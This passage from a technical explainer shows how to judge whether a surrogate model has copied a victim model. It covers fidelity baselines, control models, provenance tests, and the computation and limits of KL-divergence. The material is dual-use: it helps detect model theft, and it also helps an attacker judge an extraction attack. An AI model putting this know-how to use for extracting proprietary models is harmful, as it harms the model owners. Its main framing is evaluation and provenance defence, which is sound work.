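Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random figure. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the team allowed for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report that among language models used as judges, the high-accuracy frontier models had more strongly correlated errors, including those from different providers. The floor is therefore likely to be further above the independence formula's value for copies of strong language models than for copies of weak ones.

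Much of the agreement between models that have not copied each other can come from a shared tendency to choose one particular wrong answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong labels on those 51 items were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

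In the study by Kim and colleagues, one unusual pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Both models finding the same questions hard could hardly explain such a close match, but the figure doesn't identify the cause. Fidelity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two models came first, and it also can't show whether both derive from a third.

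### A baseline for each question

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built a baseline that allows for tempting wrong answers. They gave questions from ten benchmarks to 38 language models, five times each. For every pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer.

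Tieman and Markou's expected rate is the product of two quantities. The first is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. If the models have error rates p and q and their errors are independent, this chance is pq/(p + q − pq). The second quantity, h, is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide, averaged over the questions. Tieman and Markou measure h on the other 36 models, whereas CAPA in effect sets it to 1/(K − 1).

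For two models with error rates of 20%, the first quantity is 0.04/0.36, or about 11%. If wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, h is one-third and the expected rate is 3.7%. If the other models' wrong answers coincide 60% of the time, the expected rate rises to 6.7%. A pair that shares wrong answers in 6.7% of these cases therefore looks suspicious if we assume an even spread, but ordinary when compared with the other models.

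The models still shared more errors than expected under this stricter baseline. The team grouped the pairs by how similar their free-form writing was, using a measure based on file compression. The average chance-corrected score was 0.17 for the most similar group and 0.09 for the least similar. Some of this excess may still reflect question difficulty, because the baseline adjusts for which wrong answer is tempting but assumes that each model fails independently of the other. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their score reflects both failing on the same question and choosing the same wrong answer.

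Evaluating a surrogate with h is difficult in practice because it requires answers from many other models to the same questions. Public leaderboards provide these for some benchmarks, but such answers are usually unavailable for private test sets.

### Two runs of the same training procedure

A surrogate often has training data and a design similar to its victim's, so the two would agree to some extent even without copying. The agreement between two models trained normally, with neither copying the other, shows how much these similarities contribute.

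Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers in the same way on separate sets of data and found that the two classifiers in a pair agree about as often as each is correct. If both have an error rate of 10%, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 19% in a ten-class task. In practice they disagree on about 10%, so they agree on about 90% instead of 81%.

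Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that nearly the same holds when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the examples. They trained many variants of standard image networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For networks with a 10% error rate, their results imply roughly 89% to 90% agreement after training on separate data and 90% to 92% after training on the same data. The pattern also held approximately when the networks learned from only 2,000 images and made far more mistakes.

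Their explanation relies on calibration. When the same network is trained many times, the runs are collectively calibrated if, among images that 80% of runs label "cat" and 20% label "dog", 80% are cats and 20% are dogs. On these images, two randomly chosen runs agree with probability 0.68, as in the earlier example of a victim whose answers vary. A single run is right with the same probability, because the true labels follow the same 80–20 split as the runs' labels. Averaged over all images, agreement between runs therefore equals accuracy.

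The rule fails when the votes aren't calibrated. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, and noted that checking it on a new data set requires labels. Jiang and colleagues themselves found exceptions when they trained on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested on another, such as sketches.

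As a rule of thumb for ordinary test data, however, it gives a much better floor than assuming independence. If the victim and surrogate are both 90% accurate and were trained similarly, a fidelity of 90% is no more than we would expect from a second training run that never saw the victim's answers.

### Control models

Formulas can only approximate the floor. A more direct method is to train a control model that is as similar to the surrogate as possible but hasn't learned from this victim, then measure its agreement with the victim on the same reference set.

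Stanton and colleagues trained their controls by distillation too. For each surrogate, they trained a control by the same procedure on the answers of a different, independently trained victim. They then measured how often the surrogate and the control each matched the first victim. If the surrogate matches it much more often than the control does, the surrogate has learned something specific to that victim. If the two match it about equally often, the agreement comes mostly from both being good at the task.

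On CIFAR-100, the controls often agreed with the victim nearly as well as the real surrogates did, even though the surrogates had trained only on the victim's answers. Much of the fidelity in those experiments was therefore not evidence of copying.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* uses a different control, a network of the same design trained on the correct labels for the same inputs. This comparison shows the total effect of learning from a victim's answers instead of labels. Some of that effect may not depend on which victim is used, since any competent victim's probabilities carry information about which classes resemble each other. A control trained on another victim's answers also receives this information, so it gives a better estimate of what the surrogate learned that is specific to its own victim.

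Once the control's fidelity C is known, it can replace E in the correction. Suppose a surrogate has a fidelity of 87%. If the control reaches 84%, the surrogate has closed (87 − 84)/(100 − 84), or 19%, of the gap between the control and 100% fidelity, which is weak evidence of copying. If the control reaches only 62%, the surrogate has closed 66% of the gap, which is strong evidence.

With a single control, a small difference between its score and the suspect's could be due to chance in training. With several, the evaluator can calculate a p-value, the probability that a model with no connection to the victim would score at least as high as the suspect. If k of n controls score that high, a simple estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 1). Reaching a p-value of 0.02 takes at least 49 controls, and with exactly 49, all of them must score below the suspect.

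Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, apply this idea to language models. They train one group of models on a victim's written reasoning and another only on reference answers. They measure how well each model predicts the victim's reasoning, and use the two groups' scores to turn a suspect's score into a p-value. With a Qwen model as the victim and smaller Llama models as suspects, the test detected every copy at a significance level of 0.02. This was a preliminary study with one victim, and its score uses more information than fidelity does.

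Training dozens of controls is expensive, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) takes them from public model repositories. It measures the share of prompts on which the suspect and the victim produce the same output token (a word or part of one), and checks whether this share is significantly higher than the suspect's agreement with each control. Controls that are much less accurate than the victim, or come from another domain, will agree less with the suspect for that reason alone, which may make an innocent model look like a copy. The method therefore selects controls from the victim's domain where possible, and otherwise uses a larger and more varied set.

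Another option is to compare the suspect with the base model it started from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) does this to remove similarities that existed before the suspected copying. In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained separately on the answers of three victims, and the method identified the right victim in each case after only 32 training examples.

Some evidence of copying doesn't depend on agreement between answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers developers an exact test of whether another model was trained independently of theirs, using records of the order of their model's training documents. An independently trained model's behavior should be unrelated to that order. The test requires substantial resources, however, and outsiders can run it only if the developer discloses at least part of the records.

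### Why surrogates stop short of perfect fidelity

An evaluator also needs to know the highest fidelity a surrogate could reach. Stanton and colleagues investigated why their surrogates' fidelity fell far short of 100% on CIFAR-100.

In their main experiment, the victim was an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of five networks, and the surrogate was a single network of the same type. The team tried many ways of enlarging or altering the set of training images. Blending pairs of images and training at a temperature of 4 worked best, giving a test fidelity of 86%. With only the usual flips and crops, the same temperature gave 84.5%, so blending added just 1.5 percentage points.

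The results were similar on ImageNet and on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The last column below is calculated from the others, using 1,000 classes for ImageNet and two for IMDB:

| Data | Networks in victim | Victim accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.72 |
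| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.58 |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.69 |

The surrogates were about as accurate as their victims in every row but disagreed with them on 9% to 15% of test inputs. Larger ensembles were easier to copy. The researchers suggest that averaging more networks may smooth the probabilities of unlikely classes.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain the shortfall. A surrogate with the same architecture as its victim can represent the victim's behaviour, since it could have the same weights. Doubling the surrogate's depth improved test fidelity by only two or three points.

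To find the cause, the team measured fidelity on the surrogate's own training images. They simplified the task to one small network copying another of the same design, and changed one type of layer so that identical weights would guarantee identical answers. After the usual 300 passes through the data, the surrogate matched the victim on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, at least ten times normal practice, it matched on 83.3%. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, lowered fidelity.

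The surrogate was therefore failing to fit answers it had already seen. To test whether the starting point was responsible, the researchers mixed the victim's final weights θ_v with random weights θ_r and began training from the mixture:

θ_start = λθ_v + (1 − λ)θ_r

When λ was 0.25 or less, the surrogate still disagreed with the victim on many images. At 0.375, fidelity on the training images jumped to nearly 100% and stayed there for higher values.

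Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. There are many separate local minima, where no small adjustment reduces the error further, and training from a random start tends to settle in one that isn't the lowest. Only a surrogate that started near the victim's final weights ended up in the same minimum as the victim. An outsider who can only query the victim doesn't have those weights, so they can't reach near-perfect fidelity this way.

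A surrogate needs varied examples to learn how the victim behaves on new inputs, but those examples also make the victim harder to fit. When the team added 50,000 artificial images, test fidelity rose, but fidelity on the training images fell to 95%. Combining rotations, vertical flips and colour changes lowered training fidelity to 60% when the victim was a single network. Yet this combination produced better test fidelity than some methods with much higher training fidelity.

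The floor and the ceiling can be close together. In a further test with the small networks, the victim was 70.5% accurate and the surrogate matched it on 77.2% of test images. The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found suggests that two networks of that accuracy, trained separately on the same labels, would agree on roughly 71% to 77% of images. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks, but it fits the finding that controls did nearly as well as real surrogates.

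### What later work has changed

Research since 2021 has confirmed that surrogates fall short of perfect fidelity, but it has changed our understanding of when copying makes a difference. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, higher fidelity often did not make the surrogate more accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* varied the amount of training data and found that distillation helped much more when the surrogate had only a fraction of the victim's training data.

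On CIFAR-100, a network trained on the labels of 10% of the images was 35.4% accurate. Training on the victim's answers to the same images raised accuracy by 25.5 points. With all the images, a network trained on the labels was 74.4% accurate, and the victim's answers added only 2.1 points. Across several data sets and amounts of data, the study found that this gain in accuracy correlated strongly with the gain in fidelity over the label-trained control.

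When data are plentiful, a label-trained control agrees with the victim because it is accurate, so the surrogate's agreement can't be much higher. When data are scarce, the control is poor and a successful copy is much easier to recognise. The control must therefore be trained on the same amount of data as the surrogate. Using far more data for the control would hide real copying, while using far less would exaggerate it.

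The link between fidelity and accuracy is less clear in language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested models on tasks including mathematical and common-sense reasoning. Distillation made the surrogates agree with their victims more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but agreement had only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation with the surrogates' performance. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the first measured fidelity on single labels or predictions and the second on patterns of reasoning.

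*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) adds that distillation introduces its own systematic distortions, however strong the victim is. A surrogate's uncertainty can therefore drift from the victim's during training, and fidelity may not reflect this if the top answers stay the same.

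## Computing KL-divergence and comparing its verdict with fidelity

Fidelity ignores how sure each model is, so it misses a surrogate that gives the victim's answers with very different confidence. KL-divergence compares the full output distributions. For one input, let pᵢ be the victim's probability for class i and qᵢ the surrogate's. The divergence from victim to surrogate is:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

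Suppose the victim gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Class | Victim p | Surrogate q | ln(p/q) | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.154 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | −0.081 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.027 nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Software that uses base-2 logarithms reports this as 0.039 bits. A single class can contribute a negative amount, as class 2 does here, but the total is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

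KL-divergence measures how quickly answers drawn at random from the victim's distribution let an observer tell which of the two models produced them. At 0.027 nats, each answer shifts the log odds towards the victim by 0.027 on average, so an observer who starts at even odds needs about 110 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1. At 0.62 nats, the observer needs about five.

For a reference set of N inputs, the evaluator computes the divergence for each input and takes the mean:

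Mean KL = (1/N) Σₙ KL(pₙ‖qₙ)

Stanton and colleagues report this mean beside fidelity. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) made the same comparison a goal for model extraction, called distributional equivalence. Two models are distributionally equivalent if their pairs of query and predicted label follow the same distribution, however the queries are generated. Measured by KL-divergence, this goal extends fidelity from matching labels to matching distributions, which Jagielski and colleagues had left to future work. The Marich attack sees only the victim's labels, but its surrogates' prediction distributions were about two to four times closer to the victim's than those of surrogates built with earlier methods for choosing queries.

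Some papers also use the word "fidelity" for such comparisons. *Privacy of Autonomous Vehicles* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2022) defines it with a distance function that the evaluator chooses, most commonly label disagreement. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) reports five measures under that heading, including KL but not label agreement. It therefore helps to check which measure a "fidelity" figure refers to.

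### Direction

Swapping the two models changes the KL-divergence. From surrogate to victim, the example above gives 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.029 nats instead of 0.027. The gap is small because the distributions are close. If the victim gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 while the surrogate gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.57 nats from victim to surrogate and 0.62 from surrogate to victim.

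The victim-to-surrogate direction, often called forward KL, weights each class by the victim's probability. It most heavily penalises a surrogate that gives almost no probability to an answer to which the victim gives appreciable probability. The reverse direction most heavily penalises a surrogate that favours an answer to which the victim gives almost no probability. Forward KL is the usual choice for judging a copy. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses it to measure how much copying changes the original model's decisions. If a paper doesn't state the direction, its figure is ambiguous, and the two possible values can differ by a factor of two or more for an overconfident surrogate.

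When the two distributions are close, direction hardly matters, and KL behaves like a squared distance. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) gives the approximation, with Δpᵢ for the change in class i:

KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ (Δpᵢ)² / pᵢ

Halving all the changes therefore cuts KL to about a quarter. Dividing by pᵢ makes KL more sensitive to changes in unlikely classes. Shifting a probability of 1% by a tenth of a percentage point produces a KL about 25 times as large as shifting one of 50% by the same amount. Because the changes are squared, divergences also don't add up along a chain of copies. If someone copies a copy, and each step shifts the probabilities by the same small amount in the same direction, the second surrogate's KL from the victim is about four times the first's.

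### A few inputs can dominate the mean

A single input among n can lower fidelity by at most 1/n, but its KL-divergence has no upper limit. Suppose 1,000 inputs each have a divergence of 0.02 nats, and then one changes so that the victim assigns a probability of 90% to a class to which the surrogate assigns one in a billion. That input's divergence rises to about 18 nats, which raises the mean from 0.020 to 0.038, while fidelity falls by 0.1 percentage points.

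KL is infinite if the surrogate assigns a probability of exactly 0 to a class that has a nonzero probability under the victim. Softmax never yields a true 0, but floating-point rounding can produce one. Some evaluators replace the zeros with a small floor, and the result then depends on the floor. If the victim assigns 1% to a class and the surrogate's probability is 0, that class adds about 0.09 nats with a floor of one in a million and 0.23 with a floor of one in a trillion. Computing the logarithms directly from the surrogate's logits is safer because it avoids the zeros.

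Because of these extremes, an evaluator should look at the individual values as well as the mean. *Near-Lossless Model Compression* does this with a histogram, the median and the interquartile range. A mean far above the median suggests that a few inputs have very high KL-divergence, and those are worth examining individually.

### Temperature

KL also depends on the temperature at which both models produce their probabilities. For a victim at (0.99, 0.01) and a surrogate at (0.51, 0.49), KL is 0.62 nats at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 4, which divides both models' logits by 4, reduces KL to 0.14 nats, although the models and their top answers stay the same.

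Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a limit that shows how strong this effect is. Subtract the victim's logits from the surrogate's, and let s be the gap between the largest and the smallest of the differences. At temperature T:

KL ≤ s² / (8T²)

If the differences between the surrogate's and victim's logits all lie within 0.4 of each other, KL can't exceed 0.02 nats at temperature T = 1, and the limit is 16 times lower at T = 4. KL values measured at different temperatures are therefore not comparable. The sensible default is the temperature at which people use the victim, normally 1, even if the surrogate was trained at a higher one.

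Adjusting the temperature can also help diagnose why the surrogate diverges from the victim. Suppose the victim assigns two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the surrogate assigns them 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence is 0.072 nats, but running only the surrogate at a temperature of 0.5 changes its output to 0.9 and 0.1. If a single temperature removes most of the divergence across a reference set, the surrogate has learned the victim's ranking of the classes and differs mainly in overall confidence. The evaluator should choose the temperature on separate inputs, because tuning it on the reference set would understate the remaining divergence.

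### What the victim has to reveal

Computing KL-divergence requires the victim's probabilities, not just its labels, because a victim can give the label "cat" whether it is 51% or 99% sure. Treating the label as a distribution with all its weight on "cat" produces misleading scores. If the victim is 70% sure, a perfect copy would score −ln 0.7, or about 0.36 nats, while a surrogate that was 100% sure of "cat" would score 0, the score that should indicate a perfect match.

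Many services return the probabilities of only the k likeliest classes. The evaluator can look up the surrogate's probabilities for those classes and then has three options for the rest. Suppose the victim gives its two best classes 0.6 and 0.3, leaving 0.1 for all others, and the surrogate gives 0.64 and 0.32, leaving 0.04:

| Treatment of the remaining classes | Result |
|---|---|
| Rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 1 | 0 |
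| Leave out the missing terms | −0.058 |
| Pool the rest into one extra class | 0.034 |

Rescaling hides the difference completely, because both models give the first class twice the probability of the second. Leaving out terms can produce a negative number, but a true KL-divergence is never negative. Pooling gives a true KL-divergence between coarser distributions, which never exceeds the full value. It may be much lower if the models divide the pooled probability differently among its classes, so it's best reported as a lower limit.

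How much of the KL-divergence pooling loses depends on k. Felicio kept the 64 likeliest tokens of language models and pooled the rest. The full calculation typically gave KL values only 0.3% higher. Keeping only a handful of classes may lose far more when the victim spreads its probability widely. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) offers a way to check this by finding the smallest number of top-ranked tokens that together hold a chosen share of the victim's probability.

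Truncation can distort the surrogate as well as the measurement. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) shows that training on only the top k probabilities pushes the probabilities of the other classes towards 0 and makes the surrogate overconfident in the listed ones. This overconfidence grows as k shrinks, and rescaling at test time would hide it. *ResOPD* (2026) finds related biases in training with reverse KL, whether the method rescales the top k probabilities or drops the remainder.

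If the victim samples each answer from its output distribution and reports only that answer's probability, the evaluator can still estimate KL, because the average of ln(p/q) over many such answers approaches the true value. But individual values vary so much that, in the three-class example, the evaluator would need nearly 7,000 answers to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true KL of 0.027.

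Defences can also distort KL-divergence measurements. Xie and colleagues list rounding the probabilities and adding noise among the ways to protect a model. An outsider who computes KL-divergence from such outputs is comparing the surrogate with the protected probabilities, which may differ from the victim's real ones.

### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.10 in the three-class example. It lies between 0 and 1, treats both models alike and can't explode because of one tiny probability. It is also the largest difference in the probability that the two models can give to any group of answers. Pinsker's inequality links it to KL:

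Total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

A KL of 0.02 nats therefore guarantees a total variation of at most 0.1, and the same bound holds for their means over a reference set. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL, which can still be very large.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two distributions' KL-divergences from their average. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. For the three-class example it is 0.007. Both alternatives are easier to compare across papers than KL with an unstated floor, but they are less sensitive to a surrogate that wrongly rules out a class.

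### Finding a value to compare with

Surrogates are often trained to minimise KL-divergence, the same measure later used to evaluate them. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) describes extraction as fitting the surrogate to the victim's probabilities under KL, and *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) trains language models on forward KL, using either full distributions or saved top-k probabilities. For such surrogates, a low KL on the training inputs shows only that the training worked, so the evaluator needs to measure KL on held-out inputs, as with fidelity.

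Many programs minimise cross-entropy, so the loss in a training log is usually not the KL itself. Cross-entropy equals KL plus the entropy of the victim's distribution, which measures the victim's uncertainty. The surrogate can't change that entropy, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises KL, but the two values differ. In the three-class example, the cross-entropy is 0.83 nats and the KL is 0.027 nats. Stanton and colleagues also point out that at very high temperatures, training comes to weight every logit equally, however little its class matters to the final distribution. The surrogate with the lowest loss at a high temperature may therefore not have the lowest KL at a temperature of 1.

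Even a correctly computed KL has no natural scale. These are the values that Stanton and colleagues measured on test data, next to the fidelity of the same surrogates:

| Data | Networks in victim | Fidelity | Mean KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| IMDB | 5 | 90.8% | 0.052 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 88.4% | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-100, small networks | 1 | 77.2% | 0.836 |

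Within each data set, the larger ensemble was easier to copy by both measures. Across data sets the rankings conflict, since the surrogate of the five-network ImageNet victim has higher fidelity but also higher KL-divergence than the surrogate of the single IMDB network. ImageNet has a thousand classes and IMDB has two, so neither comparison shows which surrogate is the better copy.

KL-divergence varies as much among language-model surrogates. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), a Qwen3 surrogate with 1.7 billion parameters reached a held-out KL of 0.43 nats from its 8-billion-parameter victim, while one with 0.6 billion parameters reached 0.83 nats from the same victim. Giving the smaller surrogate 1,024 of the victim's probabilities per token instead of 64 lowered its KL only to 0.73 nats.

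As with fidelity, interpreting KL-divergence requires a control model for scale. If the surrogate's mean KL is 0.12 nats and the control's is 0.13, the surrogate has learned almost nothing specific from the victim's answers. If the control's is 0.90, the surrogate's mean KL is 87% lower than the control's.

At the other end of the scale, even the victim's own weights may not give a KL of exactly 0. Wu and Xu ran one set of weights, those of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through different programs and number formats. They compared the first token of each answer to 500 questions with the output of a high-precision run:

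| How the program ran the weights | Mean KL (nats) | Total variation | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, finer format | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| 16-bit numbers, coarser format | 0.0008 | 0.010 | 1.8% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.010 | 0.036 | 4.4% |
| Coarser 16-bit format with extra rounding | 0.067 | 0.071 | 7.4% |

Nobody had trained a surrogate here, and each program reproduced its own output exactly when the researchers repeated a sample of prompts. An evaluator who runs the victim in one program and the surrogate in another could mistake differences of this size for flaws in the surrogate.

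### When the two measures disagree

Goel and colleagues give two pairs of outputs that show why labels alone can mislead. The values below follow from the formulas above:

| Victim | Surrogate | Same top answer? | KL (nats) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.49, 0.51) | (0.51, 0.49) | no | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.51, 0.49) | yes | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

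In the first row, both models assign probabilities close to 50%, but their labels differ. In the second, the victim assigns its label a probability close to 100% and the surrogate stays near 50%, yet the labels match. Fidelity would be 0% at a KL of 0.0008 if every input were like the first row, and 100% at a KL nearly 800 times as high if every input were like the second. All three divergences rank the pairs the same way, so the conflict is between labels and probabilities and isn't specific to KL.

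Near-ties are common enough in real models to matter. In Wu and Xu's experiment, 39 of the 500 questions had a gap of less than 0.25 between the two highest logits, so the most likely token was less than 1.3 times as probable as the runner-up. In all five 16-bit runs without the extra rounding, every changed answer was to one of those 39 questions. Low numerical precision can also produce exact ties, in which case the top answer depends on how the software breaks them. Felicio found exact ties on about 1% of tokens in a typical case and 6% in the worst.

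### The smallest divergence that can change the top answer

How far must a surrogate move from the victim before its label can differ? Let p₁ and p₂ be the victim's largest and second-largest probabilities. The smallest KL from victim to surrogate that allows a different top answer is:

KL_min = p₁ ln(2p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ ln(2p₂ / (p₁ + p₂))

The derivation has four steps:

1. To choose some other class j, the surrogate must give j at least as much probability as it gives the victim's top class, so qⱼ ≥ q₁.
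2. The cheapest such surrogate has an exact tie, qⱼ = q₁. KL is 0 at the victim's own distribution and, because it is convex, never falls along a straight line leading away from it. Going beyond the tie can't reduce the cost.
3. Minimising KL under the tie, with all probabilities still adding up to 1, gives q₁ = qⱼ = (p₁ + pⱼ)/2 and leaves every other class unchanged. The two contenders simply share their combined probability equally. Putting these values into the definition of KL gives the formula above, with pⱼ in place of p₂.
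4. The derivative of that cost with respect to pⱼ is ln(2pⱼ / (p₁ + pⱼ)), which is negative as long as pⱼ is below p₁. A stronger rival is cheaper to promote, so the cheapest is the victim's second choice.

In the three-class example, p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.147 nats. The surrogate's divergence of 0.027 nats is far below that, so its top answer had to match the victim's. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) proves a corresponding result for a wider family of divergences, measured in the opposite direction, from surrogate to victim. For KL, the threshold in that direction is −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²). When p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, it is 0.51 nats, compared with 0.37 nats from victim to surrogate.

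The threshold turns a mean KL into a limit on confident disagreements. If the victim is at least 90% sure, p₂ is at most 0.1, and any surrogate that disagrees has a KL of at least 0.368 nats on that input. Since no input has a negative KL, a share s of such disagreements makes the mean at least 0.368s. This is Markov's inequality. At a mean KL of 0.02, s is at most 0.02/0.368, or about 5.4% of the reference set. Other levels of confidence give these limits:

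| Victim's confidence, at least | Smallest KL for a different answer | Largest possible share at a mean KL of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 99% |
| 70% | 0.082 | 24% |
| 80% | 0.193 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.368 | 5.4% |
| 99% | 0.637 | 3.1% |

The shares are fractions of all inputs, so if the victim is 90% sure on only half of them, up to 10.9% of that half could have different labels. A mean KL of 0.02 doesn't guarantee any label agreement on inputs where the victim is barely above 50%. A KL below the threshold rules out disagreement on an input, but the top answers may still match however large the KL is, as they do when the victim is at (0.51, 0.49) and the surrogate at (0.99, 0.01).

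Felicio proves a similar limit with total variation, which must be at least half the gap between p₁ and p₂ before the label can change. Pinsker's inequality converts a mean KL of 0.02 to a mean total variation of at most 0.1. For a victim that gives its top label 90% probability, Felicio's limit then allows up to 25% disagreement, which is much weaker than the 5.4% calculated directly from KL. These limits are useful when a paper reports mean KL but not fidelity. Someone with both models' outputs can just count the disagreements.

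### How KL and changed labels move together in practice

In practice, disagreements are much rarer than these limits allow. The best evidence comes from compressed language models, whose weights have been rounded or partly deleted. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that KL correlated well with "flips", which are answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. Felicio measured changes in the top token directly, on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models.

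For one model on one kind of text, the share of changed tokens grew roughly with the square root of KL, because a small disturbance shifts the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of that size. A large improvement in KL can therefore bring only a modest improvement in fidelity. For example, one compression method that adapts the model during training cut KL to between 29% and 57% of its value under ordinary rounding, but cut the share of changed tokens only to between 55% and 77%.

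The same KL corresponded to up to four times as many changed tokens for some models and kinds of text as for others, mostly because KL is averaged over inputs. Suppose one reference set has a KL of 0.02 on every input, and another has 0.2 on a tenth of its inputs and 0 on the rest. The mean is 0.02 in both. If changes follow the square root of KL on each input, the second set will have about a third as many changes as the first. Solutions to school mathematics problems resemble the second set, since most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

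Total variation doesn't have this problem. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the mean total variation, and for 95% of the copies the ratio lay between 0.89 and 1.29. Felicio then compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. KL was lower for the copy with more changes in 11% of pairs, while total variation was lower for that copy in 1%. Within one model and one text, KL misranked only 0.2% of pairs. KL is therefore useful for ranking surrogates of the same victim on the same reference set, but not for comparing results across papers. However, Felicio did not test distillation, and total variation may not be so close to the share of changed tokens for surrogates, because their errors may not resemble random disturbances of the victim's logits.

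Two copies can also score about the same on both measures and still differ in quality. Felicio compared two copies of the language model Gemma-3-4B, made by deleting weights in different ways. Both had a KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same share of changed tokens. On the mathematics problems, one copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### What each combination means

In what follows, "high" and "low" are relative to a control model on the same reference set.

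High fidelity with low KL-divergence is the best result a surrogate can get on these two measures. On inputs like those tested, such a surrogate gives the same answers as the victim with about the same confidence, so it can replace the victim whether a later step uses only the label or the probabilities too.

When fidelity and KL-divergence are both high, the surrogate mostly makes the same decisions as the victim but with different confidence. Whether this matters depends on how the model is used. Suppose a clinic refers a patient to a doctor whenever the model is less than 80% confident in its diagnosis. If the victim is 95% confident and the surrogate gives the same diagnosis with 75% confidence, the clinic would refer the patient only if it used the surrogate. The evaluator should first compare the mean KL with the median to see whether a few inputs account for the high mean, and then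 check whether a single change of temperature removes the gap in confidence.

Low fidelity with low KL usually means that the victim's top two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, are nearly equal on many inputs. The surrogate may still be an excellent copy. Sorting the disagreements by the gap between p₁ and p₂ will confirm this if the gap is small for nearly all of them. Someone who needs identical labels still can't rely on the surrogate for those inputs, and perhaps shouldn't rely on the victim's labels there either.

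Low fidelity with high KL means that the surrogate is a poor copy on this reference set. Someone may still have tried to copy the victim, since a surrogate trained on too few answers, or on the wrong kind of inputs, would give the same result. As with fidelity, measuring again on the surrogate's training inputs helps to show whether the data or the training was at fault.

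## What a fidelity of 85 to 90 percent shows and does not show

People often judge a copy by a fixed fidelity threshold instead of comparing it with a control model. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines an attack as successful if the surrogate's fidelity on a validation set reaches the attacker's goal t within a budget of q queries. The definition works with any t and gives no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.95.

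Dreadnode's *Extraction*, a guide to the company's security-testing software, describes a surrogate with a fidelity above about 0.9 as "a functional clone", but gives no evidence for that threshold. Overall fidelity can be misleading when one class is rare, as in the guide's own example of a fraud detector. If the detector flags 2% of transactions, a program that calls every transaction legitimate agrees with it 98% of the time without ever querying it. Dreadnode's software also reports fidelity for each class, which would expose this program because it would score 100% on legitimate transactions and 0% on flagged ones.

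### What could justify a threshold

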